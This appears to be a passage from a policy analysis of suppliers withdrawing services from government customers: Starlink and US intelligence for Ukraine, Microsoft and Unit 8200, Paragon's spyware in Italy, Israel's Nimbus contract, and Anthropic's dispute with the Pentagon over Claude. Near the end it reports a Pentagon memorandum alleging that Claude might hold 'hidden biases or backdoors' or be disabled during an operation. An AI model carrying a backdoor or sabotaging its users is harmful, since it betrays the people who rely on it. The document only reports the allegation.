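On 3 March Trump paused military aid to push Zelensky towards a quick settlement, according to *Trump pauses U.S. military aid to Ukraine* (Madhani, Miller and Mascaro, 2025). The next day Zelensky called the Oval Office meeting regrettable and proposed a truce in the air and at sea if Russia would do the same.

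On 5 March, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing and said he expected the pause to "go away". Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz, said the president would consider restoring help once the two sides had arranged peace talks and taken unspecified confidence-building measures. One source quoted in Cyprus Mail's *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025) said Washington had stopped everything, including the data Ukraine used to aim at Russian targets, while another said the cut was only partial. Officials never published its scope or exact start.

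Ukraine lost access to commercial satellite images from companies such as Maxar on 6 March. It had been getting them through a portal that an American intelligence agency runs for images the US government has bought. The agency told ABC News that it had suspended Ukraine's access under the administration's directive (Seyler 2025). Maxar said in a statement carried by Arab News that the decision was the government's and that each of its customers chooses how to share what it buys.

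Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian energy facilities on the night before 7 March, and Zelensky repeated his call for a mutual halt to such strikes. Carleton University's *March 2025* (2025), a log of the month's events, also records the French defence minister saying that France was giving Ukraine military intelligence.

On 9 March Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but added that he would never turn it off or use it as a bargaining chip. Poland's foreign minister replied that Poland paid about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable.

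At talks with the United States in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March, Ukraine said it was ready to accept a 30-day ceasefire, "subject to acceptance and concurrent implementation by the Russian Federation" (joint statement, quoted in VOA, 2025). The United States immediately lifted its pause on intelligence and arms. The next day, Ukrainian users told reporters that their satellite pictures were coming back (Euromaidan Press, *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*, 2025).

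The damage the week did at the front is hard to judge. Russian troops were then driving Ukraine out of the part of Russia's Kursk region it had held since August 2024, and by 13 March they had retaken Sudzha, the main town there. Some Ukrainian officers blamed the loss of American data. But Russian drones had been attacking the supply road into the area for weeks, and Ukraine would probably have lost the town anyway, perhaps more slowly and with fewer deaths.

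### How much of Ukraine's shift the cut-off explains

Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* treats the episode as showing how far intelligence support can serve as leverage. The timing supports that view, since Ukraine went from arguing with Trump to accepting his proposal in eleven days, and Washington restored supply within hours of the acceptance.

Ukraine conceded less than this suggests. Zelensky had offered a truce in the air and at sea on 4 March, before anyone had confirmed the intelligence cut, and France had suggested a similar idea two days earlier. At Jeddah, Ukraine extended the offer to the whole front line, as Babel's *The US resumes aid and intelligence sharing* reports, and stopped insisting on security guarantees first. European governments were also urging Zelensky to repair relations with Trump, so he had reasons to soften his position even without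 the intelligence cut.

Ukraine also had no obligations under the ceasefire unless Russia agreed. If Zelensky expected President Vladimir Putin to refuse, he gave up little by accepting and made Putin look like the obstacle. Putin attached conditions on 13 March, and on 18 March he agreed only to stop attacking energy facilities for 30 days. G in the inequality was therefore small, so even a moderate threat would have been enough. The cut-off probably explains most of Ukraine's final move from a partial truce to a full one, and nearly all of the speed of that move. It is poor evidence that Washington could have forced a much larger concession from Zelensky, such as giving up territory.

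### Starlink before 2026

SpaceX began sending terminals to Ukraine within days of the invasion, and the Ukrainian army soon relied on them for much of its communications. The company then had to decide which operations it would support.

SpaceX's best-known decision about Ukrainian service concerned Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. In September 2022, Ukrainian explosive sea drones lost their connection while on their way to attack the Russian fleet there. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch coverage off. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable it because SpaceX would then have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Both men agree that Musk personally decided not to support the attack, though they had disagreed about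 whether he withdrew service or declined to extend it.

The Kherson episode is less certain. Reuters (2025) reported that Musk ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's southern counteroffensive that same September. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, three people told the agency that he gave the order to a senior engineer and that it covered the area near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. Five people described panicked Ukrainian calls to the Pentagon while the service was down. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Several witnesses described the outage, but the evidence that Musk ordered it comes from unnamed sources. Ukraine still took Beryslav in November.

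SpaceX announced its next restriction publicly. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink as a weapon and had taken steps to stop soldiers from steering drones with it. The restriction was a usage policy with some technical enforcement, and Ukrainian units kept finding ways around it. That June the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. Ukraine's army now also uses Starshield, SpaceX's military version.

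Russian troops were getting terminals through middlemen, although SpaceX says it does not sell to Russia. SpaceX found these terminals hard to block because a Russian terminal in occupied territory looked much like a Ukrainian one a few kilometres away. In early 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government solved most of the problem with a register of approved terminals. SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals, and Ukrainian officials reported that Russian units had lost communications. SpaceX and the government also limited how fast a civilian terminal could move, so that Russia could not fly one on a long-range drone. These measures helped Ukraine a lot, but they also let SpaceX tell its users apart much more precisely and made Ukraine's access depend on registration.

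### The speed limit of October 2026

Nineteen months after Jeddah, Washington put pressure on Ukraine again. Diesel prices had risen sharply since the American and Israeli war with Iran began in February 2026, and Trump blamed Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries for part of the rise. On 9 October he announced a deal to buy Russian diesel. An American official said Trump had made the deal after Zelensky ignored his requests (Ravid, 2026, *U.S. official*). On 11 October Trump declared an "energy ceasefire" of which Kyiv had no advance notice, and Ukraine stopped striking refineries.

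American officials backed this up by calling senior commanders and threatening to end both intelligence sharing and the scheme through which NATO members buy American weapons for Ukraine, according to one Ukrainian official cited in *US threatens to cut intel sharing with Ukraine* (Rushton, 2026). The scheme had delivered $6.7 billion worth of weapons in its first year.

Then the service got worse while Ukraine was complying. On 13 October, without warning, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when they moved above a certain speed. Soldiers cancelled missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The next day connections improved at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour, but this did little to help air defence because Russia's most common attack drones fly at around 180. Zelensky also said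 that Ukraine had gone two nights without any allied warning of ballistic missiles heading for Kyiv. Trump said that the United States was still sharing intelligence.

On 15 October a Ukrainian drone attack set fire to a refinery in Russia's Ryazan region. The Jerusalem Post's *Volodymyr Zelensky resumes attacks on Russian refineries after US withdraws intelligence* quotes Zelensky telling the *Financial Times*, "The block (on attacking refineries) is out." He would stop again only in exchange for more American Patriot interceptors. SpaceX's limits lasted until 24 October, when Ukraine's defence ministry measured stable connections at speeds above 400 kilometres an hour. The ministry credited the change to Zelensky's firm stance. *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress had also criticised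 the restrictions. No public record shows Ukraine giving anything in return, though it may have done so privately.

Nobody has admitted to making the decision for political reasons. Musk first said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and set any speed limits. Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no such directive, and Trump denied that the White House was involved. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown after discussing it with Trump, though Reuters could not immediately confirm this (*Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports*, 2026). On the day service returned, Musk changed his explanation. In a post quoted in AFP's *Musk accuses Ukraine of violating Starlink's terms of service* (2026), he wrote that Ukraine's military had broken Starlink's terms by using it for "offensive drone strikes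 to kill people", and that the company had closed the loophole.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, replied that long-standing limits on the civilian service already made such strikes impossible (Gatopoulos, 2026, *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms*). A simpler objection is that Starshield is the military version, so a rule against using the civilian version for attacks hardly explains why Starshield slowed down.

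Even if Musk's account is right, a speed limit is a crude way to enforce a rule about what terminals are used for. SpaceX can tell how fast a terminal is moving, but an interceptor chasing a Russian drone and an attack drone heading for a target fly at much the same speed. The limit grounded both, along with drones carrying supplies to soldiers.

The threat failed on refineries even though Ukraine had every reason to believe it. G was larger than at Jeddah, since refinery strikes were one of Ukraine's few ways to hurt Russia's economy. The order of events probably mattered too. The inequality assumes that a customer who respects the limit keeps its supply. Let r be the chance that the customer loses the supply even if it complies. The condition becomes

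(p × q − r) × L × (1 − s) > G

Suppose p and q are both 0.9, L is 40, s is 0.2 and G is 10. If compliance is safe, r is 0 and the left side is 25.9, which is more than G, so the limit holds. If the customer thinks there is a 60 percent chance of losing the supply even if it complies, r is 0.6 and the left side falls to 6.7, so the limit fails. Ukraine had stopped its strikes and lost its connections two days later, so it had little reason to think that complying would protect it.

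### What Europe could replace by late 2026

European governments had started looking for substitutes before October. Eutelsat, the French operator of the OneWeb satellite network, said in April 2025 that Germany had been paying for Ukraine's access for about a year. Fewer than a thousand OneWeb terminals were in use there, against roughly 50,000 from Starlink. Bohdanets (2026), in *Can Europe Fill the Gap?*, finds that Ukraine's dependence on American intelligence is real but narrower than people often assume. Combining that analysis with Averre's survey of satellite projects gives this picture:

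| American supply | Possible replacement | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and intercepted signals | European services, with Ukraine doing some of the analysis | Feasible if the Europeans coordinate what they send |
| Missile launch warning | None yet | Only the United States has it |
| Portable satellite internet | OneWeb, with over 600 satellites | Works now, but terminals cost up to $10,000, and the lightest military one weighs about 9 kg |
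| | IRIS², the EU's planned network of 348 satellites | First launches expected in 2029 |
| | A network planned by the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia | Agreement signed on 22 October; first satellites expected in 2028 |
| | OBRIA, a Ukrainian and Danish project | One test satellite in orbit |

President Emmanuel Macron said in January 2026 that France was providing two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. But Europe has no equivalent of the American satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, a Chatham House researcher says in The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data* (2026). Ukraine could therefore get most of its intelligence from Europe and still have no way to warn Kyiv of incoming missiles in time.

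Alternatives to Starlink are expensive. The EU put IRIS² at €10.6 billion when it signed the contract in December 2024, and the budget has grown since. Canada has signed a CA$2.3 billion contract with the satellite company Telesat. *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes Telesat's network as a possible reserve for Ukraine. Changing networks would also mean replacing thousands of terminals, since Starlink's cannot connect to other operators' satellites. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites, about eighteen times as many as OneWeb.

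Even the alternatives to Starlink rely on SpaceX for launches. SpaceX launched OBRIA's test satellite on 1 October, and Eutelsat is preparing to launch the first 32 replacements for its ageing OneWeb satellites on SpaceX rockets too. Europe has its own rockets, but they fly much less often and cost more.

### What using the switch costs the supplier

Before March 2025, Ukraine could reasonably doubt that Washington would cut off an army in the middle of a war. Suppose q, the chance of a cutoff, was 0.3, with the other numbers unchanged and compliance again safe. The expected cost of defying the United States is then 8.6, less than the gain of 10. After an actual cutoff, q might rise to 0.9 and the cost to 25.9, so the limit holds. But the customer then starts building substitutes. When s reaches 0.7, the cost falls to 9.7, and the limit no longer holds even though the supplier's threats are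 now credible.

A supplier's advantage lasts longer when its product takes longer to replace. Turkey needed decades to build an arms industry after the American embargo of the 1970s. Europe will need at least until the end of this decade to replace American portable satellite internet, and probably longer for missile warning. The United States was therefore able to pressure Ukraine twice in nineteen months without losing it as a customer. An AI company would have much less time, since Trump gave American agencies only six months to replace Claude.

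Customers also start to prefer suppliers with less power over them. InternetUA's *Starlink Маска втрачає монополію* (2026) reports that after the October restrictions Eutelsat's chief executive, Jean-François Fallacher, said on French television that he could not end service to a country on his own, because the board decides. Eutelsat's shares had already risen sharply when the trouble began. Its OneWeb service is slower, heavier and more expensive than Starlink, but its selling point is that nobody can switch it off on a whim. A government choosing an AI supplier can seek the same assurance by requiring a copy of the model that runs on its own closed network.

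## Cloud and spyware companies that cut off a government customer

SpaceX could tell how fast a Ukrainian terminal was moving, but not what it was being used for. Microsoft and Paragon, an Israeli spyware maker, knew even less about what some of their government customers were doing. In 2025, each company at least partly cut off one of these customers in a dispute over the surveillance of civilians. In both cases, outsiders discovered the surveillance before the company did.

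### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence service, was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published by one of the partners, +972 Magazine, traces the project to a late 2021 meeting between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure. This let the unit store the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects it had room for before.

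The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though they did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for one in the recordings. Several sources said the recordings had prevented attacks on Israelis.

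Microsoft said that it thought its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, that it never knew of the surveillance, and that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. One intelligence source found it hard to believe that the company's Israeli executives didn't know, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to ask, since in 2023 it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

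In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced that interviews with dozens of staff and a review of documents had turned up no sign that the Israeli military had broken the company's terms. It admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines. After the Guardian's later report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review with help from technical consultants.

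Neither Microsoft nor the law firm opened the customer's files. Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had looked only at the company's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. Evidence in these records about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services supported parts of the Guardian's story. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company told the ministry that it had decided to disable certain services and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used them within the terms.

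So Microsoft already had some of the relevant evidence. Its first review had also gone through company documents, but the second team knew from the Guardian's reporting which customer, data centre and kind of data to look for. Smith thanked the newspaper and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft's proof was still incomplete, because it never heard any of the recordings. It acted on a strong suspicion, whereas the State Department had cited incomplete information when it allowed bomb shipments to Israel to continue in 2024.

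### What Microsoft switched off and what it left running

Microsoft cut off specified subscriptions used by one unit, including cloud storage and AI services. It kept supplying the rest of the ministry with software, cloud services and AI tools such as translation, and kept helping to defend Israel against cyberattacks. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group led by Microsoft workers, called the decision unprecedented but told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the vast majority" of the military contract was intact (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

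Unnamed military officials told Israeli reporters that the unit had expected the cut-off, backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing (Fabian, *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*). *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) quotes the officials as saying there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials would probably have said this whether or not it was true.

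The data's movements are better evidence. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian follow-up republished by the Irish Examiner, reported that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands in early August. Intelligence sources said it was going to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian.

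The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, later gave Ireland's data protection regulator screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reports the allegation that the transfer began on 7 August, the day after the Guardian's first report, and that Microsoft made it possible by raising the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once. Microsoft opened its review on 15 August. Moving 8,000 terabytes in the eight days before that would require an average of 93 gigabits a second, so higher limits may well have mattered. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the transfer had not impeded the investigation.

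In the same reply, Microsoft said that its decision had led the customer to store the data with another provider. This is the strongest evidence that the archive survived, because Microsoft wanted credit for stopping mass surveillance and had no reason to volunteer it. The surveillance almost certainly moved elsewhere. The unit may have lost some time and money and had to rebuild tools that relied on Microsoft's AI services, but nobody has published evidence of an interruption.

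Microsoft's best chance to affect the surveillance itself came in the first days of August, when much of the archive was still on its servers. If the unit had no other copy, freezing the account would have threatened it with the loss of years of recordings. By 25 September, Microsoft could threaten only the loss of a service that other companies also sell. But a freeze would have meant withholding a customer's property based on a newspaper report. Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if they are often cut off.

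### What came out afterwards

Microsoft then examined its Israeli branch. In May 2026 the branch's head, Alon Haimovich, announced he was leaving, and several managers in its governance department also left. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that headquarters suspected the branch had not been fully open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, headquarters apparently also feared that other Israeli bodies were breaking Microsoft's terms with the branch's knowledge, which could expose the company to lawsuits and fines in Europe.

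Microsoft published its final summary of the outside review in June, with the same findings as in September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that the summary did not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously, and a look at how it manages security clearances in certain countries. It did not say why it would look at clearances, but an employee whose clearance comes from the customer's government may not be free to tell managers abroad what the customer is doing.

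Israeli defence units responded to the cut-off by moving much of their cloud work from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, according to Globes. The ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one that covers mainly office software.

Microsoft is still learning about its customers from outsiders. On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Al Munasseq, an Israeli app through which Palestinians apply for permits to work, travel or get medical treatment. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, whistleblowers' records reviewed by technologists at Amnesty International indicate that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring and login functions. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App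 Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that the Israeli unit running the app calls it "entirely voluntary". Microsoft told Anadolu that it does not monitor what customers run, for data protection reasons.

### Paragon and Italy

Paragon sells Graphite, a program that secretly reads the messages on a target's phone, including those in encrypted apps. The company presented itself as more responsible than its rival NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware several governments had used against journalists and dissidents. Paragon's contracts with Italy's intelligence services barred the services from using Graphite on journalists or human rights activists.

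On 31 January 2025, Meta's messaging service WhatsApp announced that it had disrupted a Graphite campaign against about 90 users, including journalists and activists. The attackers added each target to a chat group and sent a PDF, which infected the phone without the target opening the file. WhatsApp could detect the attack because the PDF travelled through its service. It then warned the people affected.

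Three of those in Italy soon went public. Francesco Cancellato edits the news site Fanpage, which had published an undercover investigation of the youth wing of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia helped found Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies spyware, examined the two activists' phones and found traces of Graphite on both.

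Within a week the Guardian and the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that Paragon had ended its Italian contracts because Italy had broken their terms. The Italian government denied spying on journalists, and a minister told parliament that the contracts were still in force. Soon afterwards the government announced that it and Paragon had agreed to suspend the use of Graphite while Italian authorities investigated.

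In June, COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, published findings confirming that both the foreign and the domestic service had used Graphite. It found that the government had lawfully authorised the surveillance of Casarini and Caccia because of suspected links to irregular immigration, not because of their human rights work. It found no evidence that either service had targeted Cancellato. According to the committee, the services suspended and then ended their contracts after the press outcry.

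Paragon gave a different account of who had ended the contracts and why. It told *Haaretz* that it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it ended the contracts when they declined. The Italian agency that coordinates the intelligence services replied that the check would have given a private company access to secret data, and that accepting it would have harmed the services' reputation abroad.

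Both accounts are self-serving, since Paragon wanted to look like a company that enforces its rules and Italy did not want to look like a customer that a supplier had dropped. But the two sides agree that Paragon asked to check and Italy refused. Graphite logs each use on the customer's servers, so Paragon could not see the log without permission. It could still leave if the customer refused, and an AI company whose model runs on a closed network could write the same right into its contract.

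COPASIR had access to the intelligence services' records, which Paragon lacked, but its inquiry covered only a short list of known names. A few days after it published its findings, Citizen Lab published forensic proof that Graphite had infected the iPhones of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist, and of a prominent European journalist who chose to remain anonymous. Citizen Lab concluded that the same Paragon customer had attacked both journalists, but it did not identify the customer.

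Even perfect logs would not have settled whether Italy broke the contract over Casarini and Caccia. The two men run a human rights organisation, so an ordinary reader would probably call them human rights activists. The government classed them as suspects in an immigration case, and the committee accepted this. A usage policy that protects a category of people does little if the customer decides who belongs to it. Microsoft's and Anthropic's bans on "mass surveillance" have the same weakness.

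Paragon had little to lose by leaving Italy and had American business to protect. An American investment firm had agreed to buy it in December 2024, and it had a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The Biden administration had paused that contract to check whether it complied with a 2023 order restricting federal use of commercial spyware that foreign governments had used against activists or journalists. A scandal in Italy could have shut Paragon out of the much larger American market. The agency revived the contract in August 2025. A supplier's threat to leave one government is more credible when a more valuable customer disapproves of what that government is doing.

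Italy could also turn to several domestic companies that make spyware for the police and intelligence services, so losing Graphite probably left it without a particularly capable tool for a while. COPASIR defended the surveillance of the two activists as lawful, and nothing in its findings suggests that the cut-off led the services to change whom they may target.

### The Nimbus contract

Israel had already considered how to stop a foreign supplier from doing what Microsoft did. In 2021 it awarded Google and Amazon a cloud contract called Project Nimbus, whose details the parties kept secret. The contract was worth $1.2 billion, according to IsraelValley's *Project Nimbus* (2026).

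In October 2025 the Guardian and the same two Israeli partners reported that the contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks the companies' terms of service. Their report was based on leaked finance ministry documents and people familiar with the negotiations. Under the reported terms, a company that cut off or restricted access would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. The government may use any service the companies offer as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to an all-lawful-uses clause, with lawfulness judged under Israeli law.

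The reporters also described a secret signal that Israel wanted in case a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell anyone. The company would have to pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the dialling code of the court's country. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 shekels would mean Italy, whose code is 39. If the company could not risk identifying the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels to show that something had happened.

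Israeli officials had also worried about such orders affecting Microsoft. +972 Magazine reported that in 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel, where the European regulators now questioning Microsoft cannot easily reach the data.

Both companies denied that they evade legal orders. Amazon said that it has a strict process for handling them and no procedure for getting around its confidentiality duties. Google said it was absurd to suggest that it was involved in anything illegal. It has long maintained that its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply to Nimbus, and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. The Israeli finance ministry denied that it makes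 companies break the law but would not discuss the contract's terms.

Google's position and the reported terms can both be true, because a usage policy may formally apply to a customer even if the contract prevents the supplier from enforcing it. The companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing the clause on suspension, but they have not. The Israeli newspaper Globes also describes protections that make it hard for Google and Amazon to cancel the contract on their own initiative, which is consistent with the reported wording.

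Despite a penalty clause, Google or Amazon could still stop serving a unit, pay the damages and defend the decision in court, and either would have to obey an American law that forbade the service. But the clause makes a cut-off more expensive, which lowers q in the inequality, and the customer knows this because it wrote the clause. According to the Guardian, Microsoft's bid for Nimbus suffered partly because the company refused some of Israel's demands. Israel gave the contract to companies that had accepted them, and four years later the defence ministry could turn to those companies when Microsoft objected.

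### Detection by outsiders, and partial withdrawal

Set side by side, the three arrangements differ most in what the supplier could see and what it would cost to act.

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Paragon and Italy | Google, Amazon and Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the customer depend on the supplier? | Little for storage, more for office software | Somewhat, though Italy has its own spyware makers | Increasingly, as defence units move over |
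| Could the supplier see the use? | Volumes and services used, but it chose not to read content | Only if the customer opened its logs | Not publicly known |
| Was a threat to stop believable? | Hardly, before August 2025 | Fairly, with American customers to protect | Barely, given the reported penalties |
| What could the customer do in return? | Give its business to rivals | Refuse an inspection | Claim penalties and sue |

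Outsiders detected the abuses because journalists had leaked documents and officers willing to talk, WhatsApp ran the service that carried the attack, and Citizen Lab had the victims' phones. An AI company's government customers will leave fewer such traces. If an analyst asks a language model to sort a list of people by how suspicious they look, nothing reaches those people's phones, and no third company carries the request. Outsiders would mostly have to rely on leaks, and leaking classified material can lead to prison.

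Press reports also warn the customer. Reporters usually ask a government for comment before they publish, so Unit 8200 may have known about the story before Microsoft's lawyers had anything to review. A supplier that detects a breach itself can decide what to do before the customer starts looking for alternatives. Microsoft could have checked its billing records for warning signs without reading any files. A military unit that suddenly needs storage for millions of hours of audio is unusual enough to justify a question. The company would still have needed staff who were willing and free to pass the answer on to headquarters.

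Microsoft's narrow cutoff avoided punishing parts of the ministry that had no role in the surveillance, and the Stimson Center had argued that narrow suspensions give a recipient less reason to change suppliers. But the company withdrew storage, which the unit could buy elsewhere within weeks, and kept supplying Windows and Office, which the ministry has been slow to replace despite pressure from Israeli finance officials. The US government had made a similar choice when it paused deliveries of the bombs that Israel could most easily do without.

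Threatening to cut off the office software would have given Microsoft more leverage, but doing so would have disrupted payroll, hospitals' dealings with the ministry and much else unrelated to phone calls. Berger asks whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should also worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel. Microsoft has not publicly answered that question. It may consider itself responsible only for the storage, in which case its withdrawal was complete and it never meant to stop the surveillance. But if it wanted the surveillance to end, it did not use its strongest means of pressure.

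## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier that refused a use

Unlike Microsoft and Paragon, which objected to things their government customers had already done, Anthropic disagreed with the Pentagon over two uses of Claude that, as far as the public record shows, nobody had yet tried. The Pentagon had promised not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic wanted to keep that promise in the contract, but the Pentagon wanted it removed. Neither side gave way, and in March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its supply chain.

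Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on 27 August.

### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic's limits on military use were only written promises. It had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly check whether they were kept. Lin found that Anthropic's role in a deployment ended when it handed the model to the department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract. The government's lawyers offered no evidence against this account.

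The promise also reached the department indirectly. Since March 2025 national security staff had used Claude Gov through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, who agreed to the usage policy. If an analyst had used it to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have needed someone to tell it, and would probably have complained first to a partner with its own defence business to protect.

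For almost two years, nobody in government seems to have minded the limits. After 18 months of vetting, the department cleared Anthropic to support top secret work. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. The agreement, worth up to $200 million, followed in July, and in August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The department recorded no supply chain concern about the company until 2 March 2026.

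### The terms Anthropic gave up and the two it kept

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email and exchanged draft contract language.

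Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that could lapse as models improve. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold records that reveal little about a person separately, but a model could read them all together. A clause permitting all lawful uses doesn't address this objection, because Amodei thought the law itself was inadequate.

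The department answered that the law sets the limits and a supplier should not add its own. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also denied that the department had any interest in the two prohibited uses, as Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth put the department's position into a strategy memorandum. Under a heading that contrasted "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The order made it harder for Michael to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would now contradict the secretary's written instruction and give every other AI supplier a reason to ask for one.

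Anthropic's offer of some flexibility backfired. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the prohibitions. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But an officer with minutes to react to an attack would understandably not want to call a company first.

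### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Then he gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, which gave the company's lawyers one of their best arguments. An official who really feared sabotage by the company would be unlikely to propose forcing it to keep supplying him.

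Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it asked for, and that some uses were beyond what today's technology can do safely. He also accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban covered cloud companies that work for the military and also sell Claude to ordinary businesses.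 The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised it.

### The designations

Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says he used two laws. One, from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the heads of agencies exclude a supplier from their information systems, including systems that contractors use for them. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

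A four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, contains the whole rationale for the designation under the 2010 law. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

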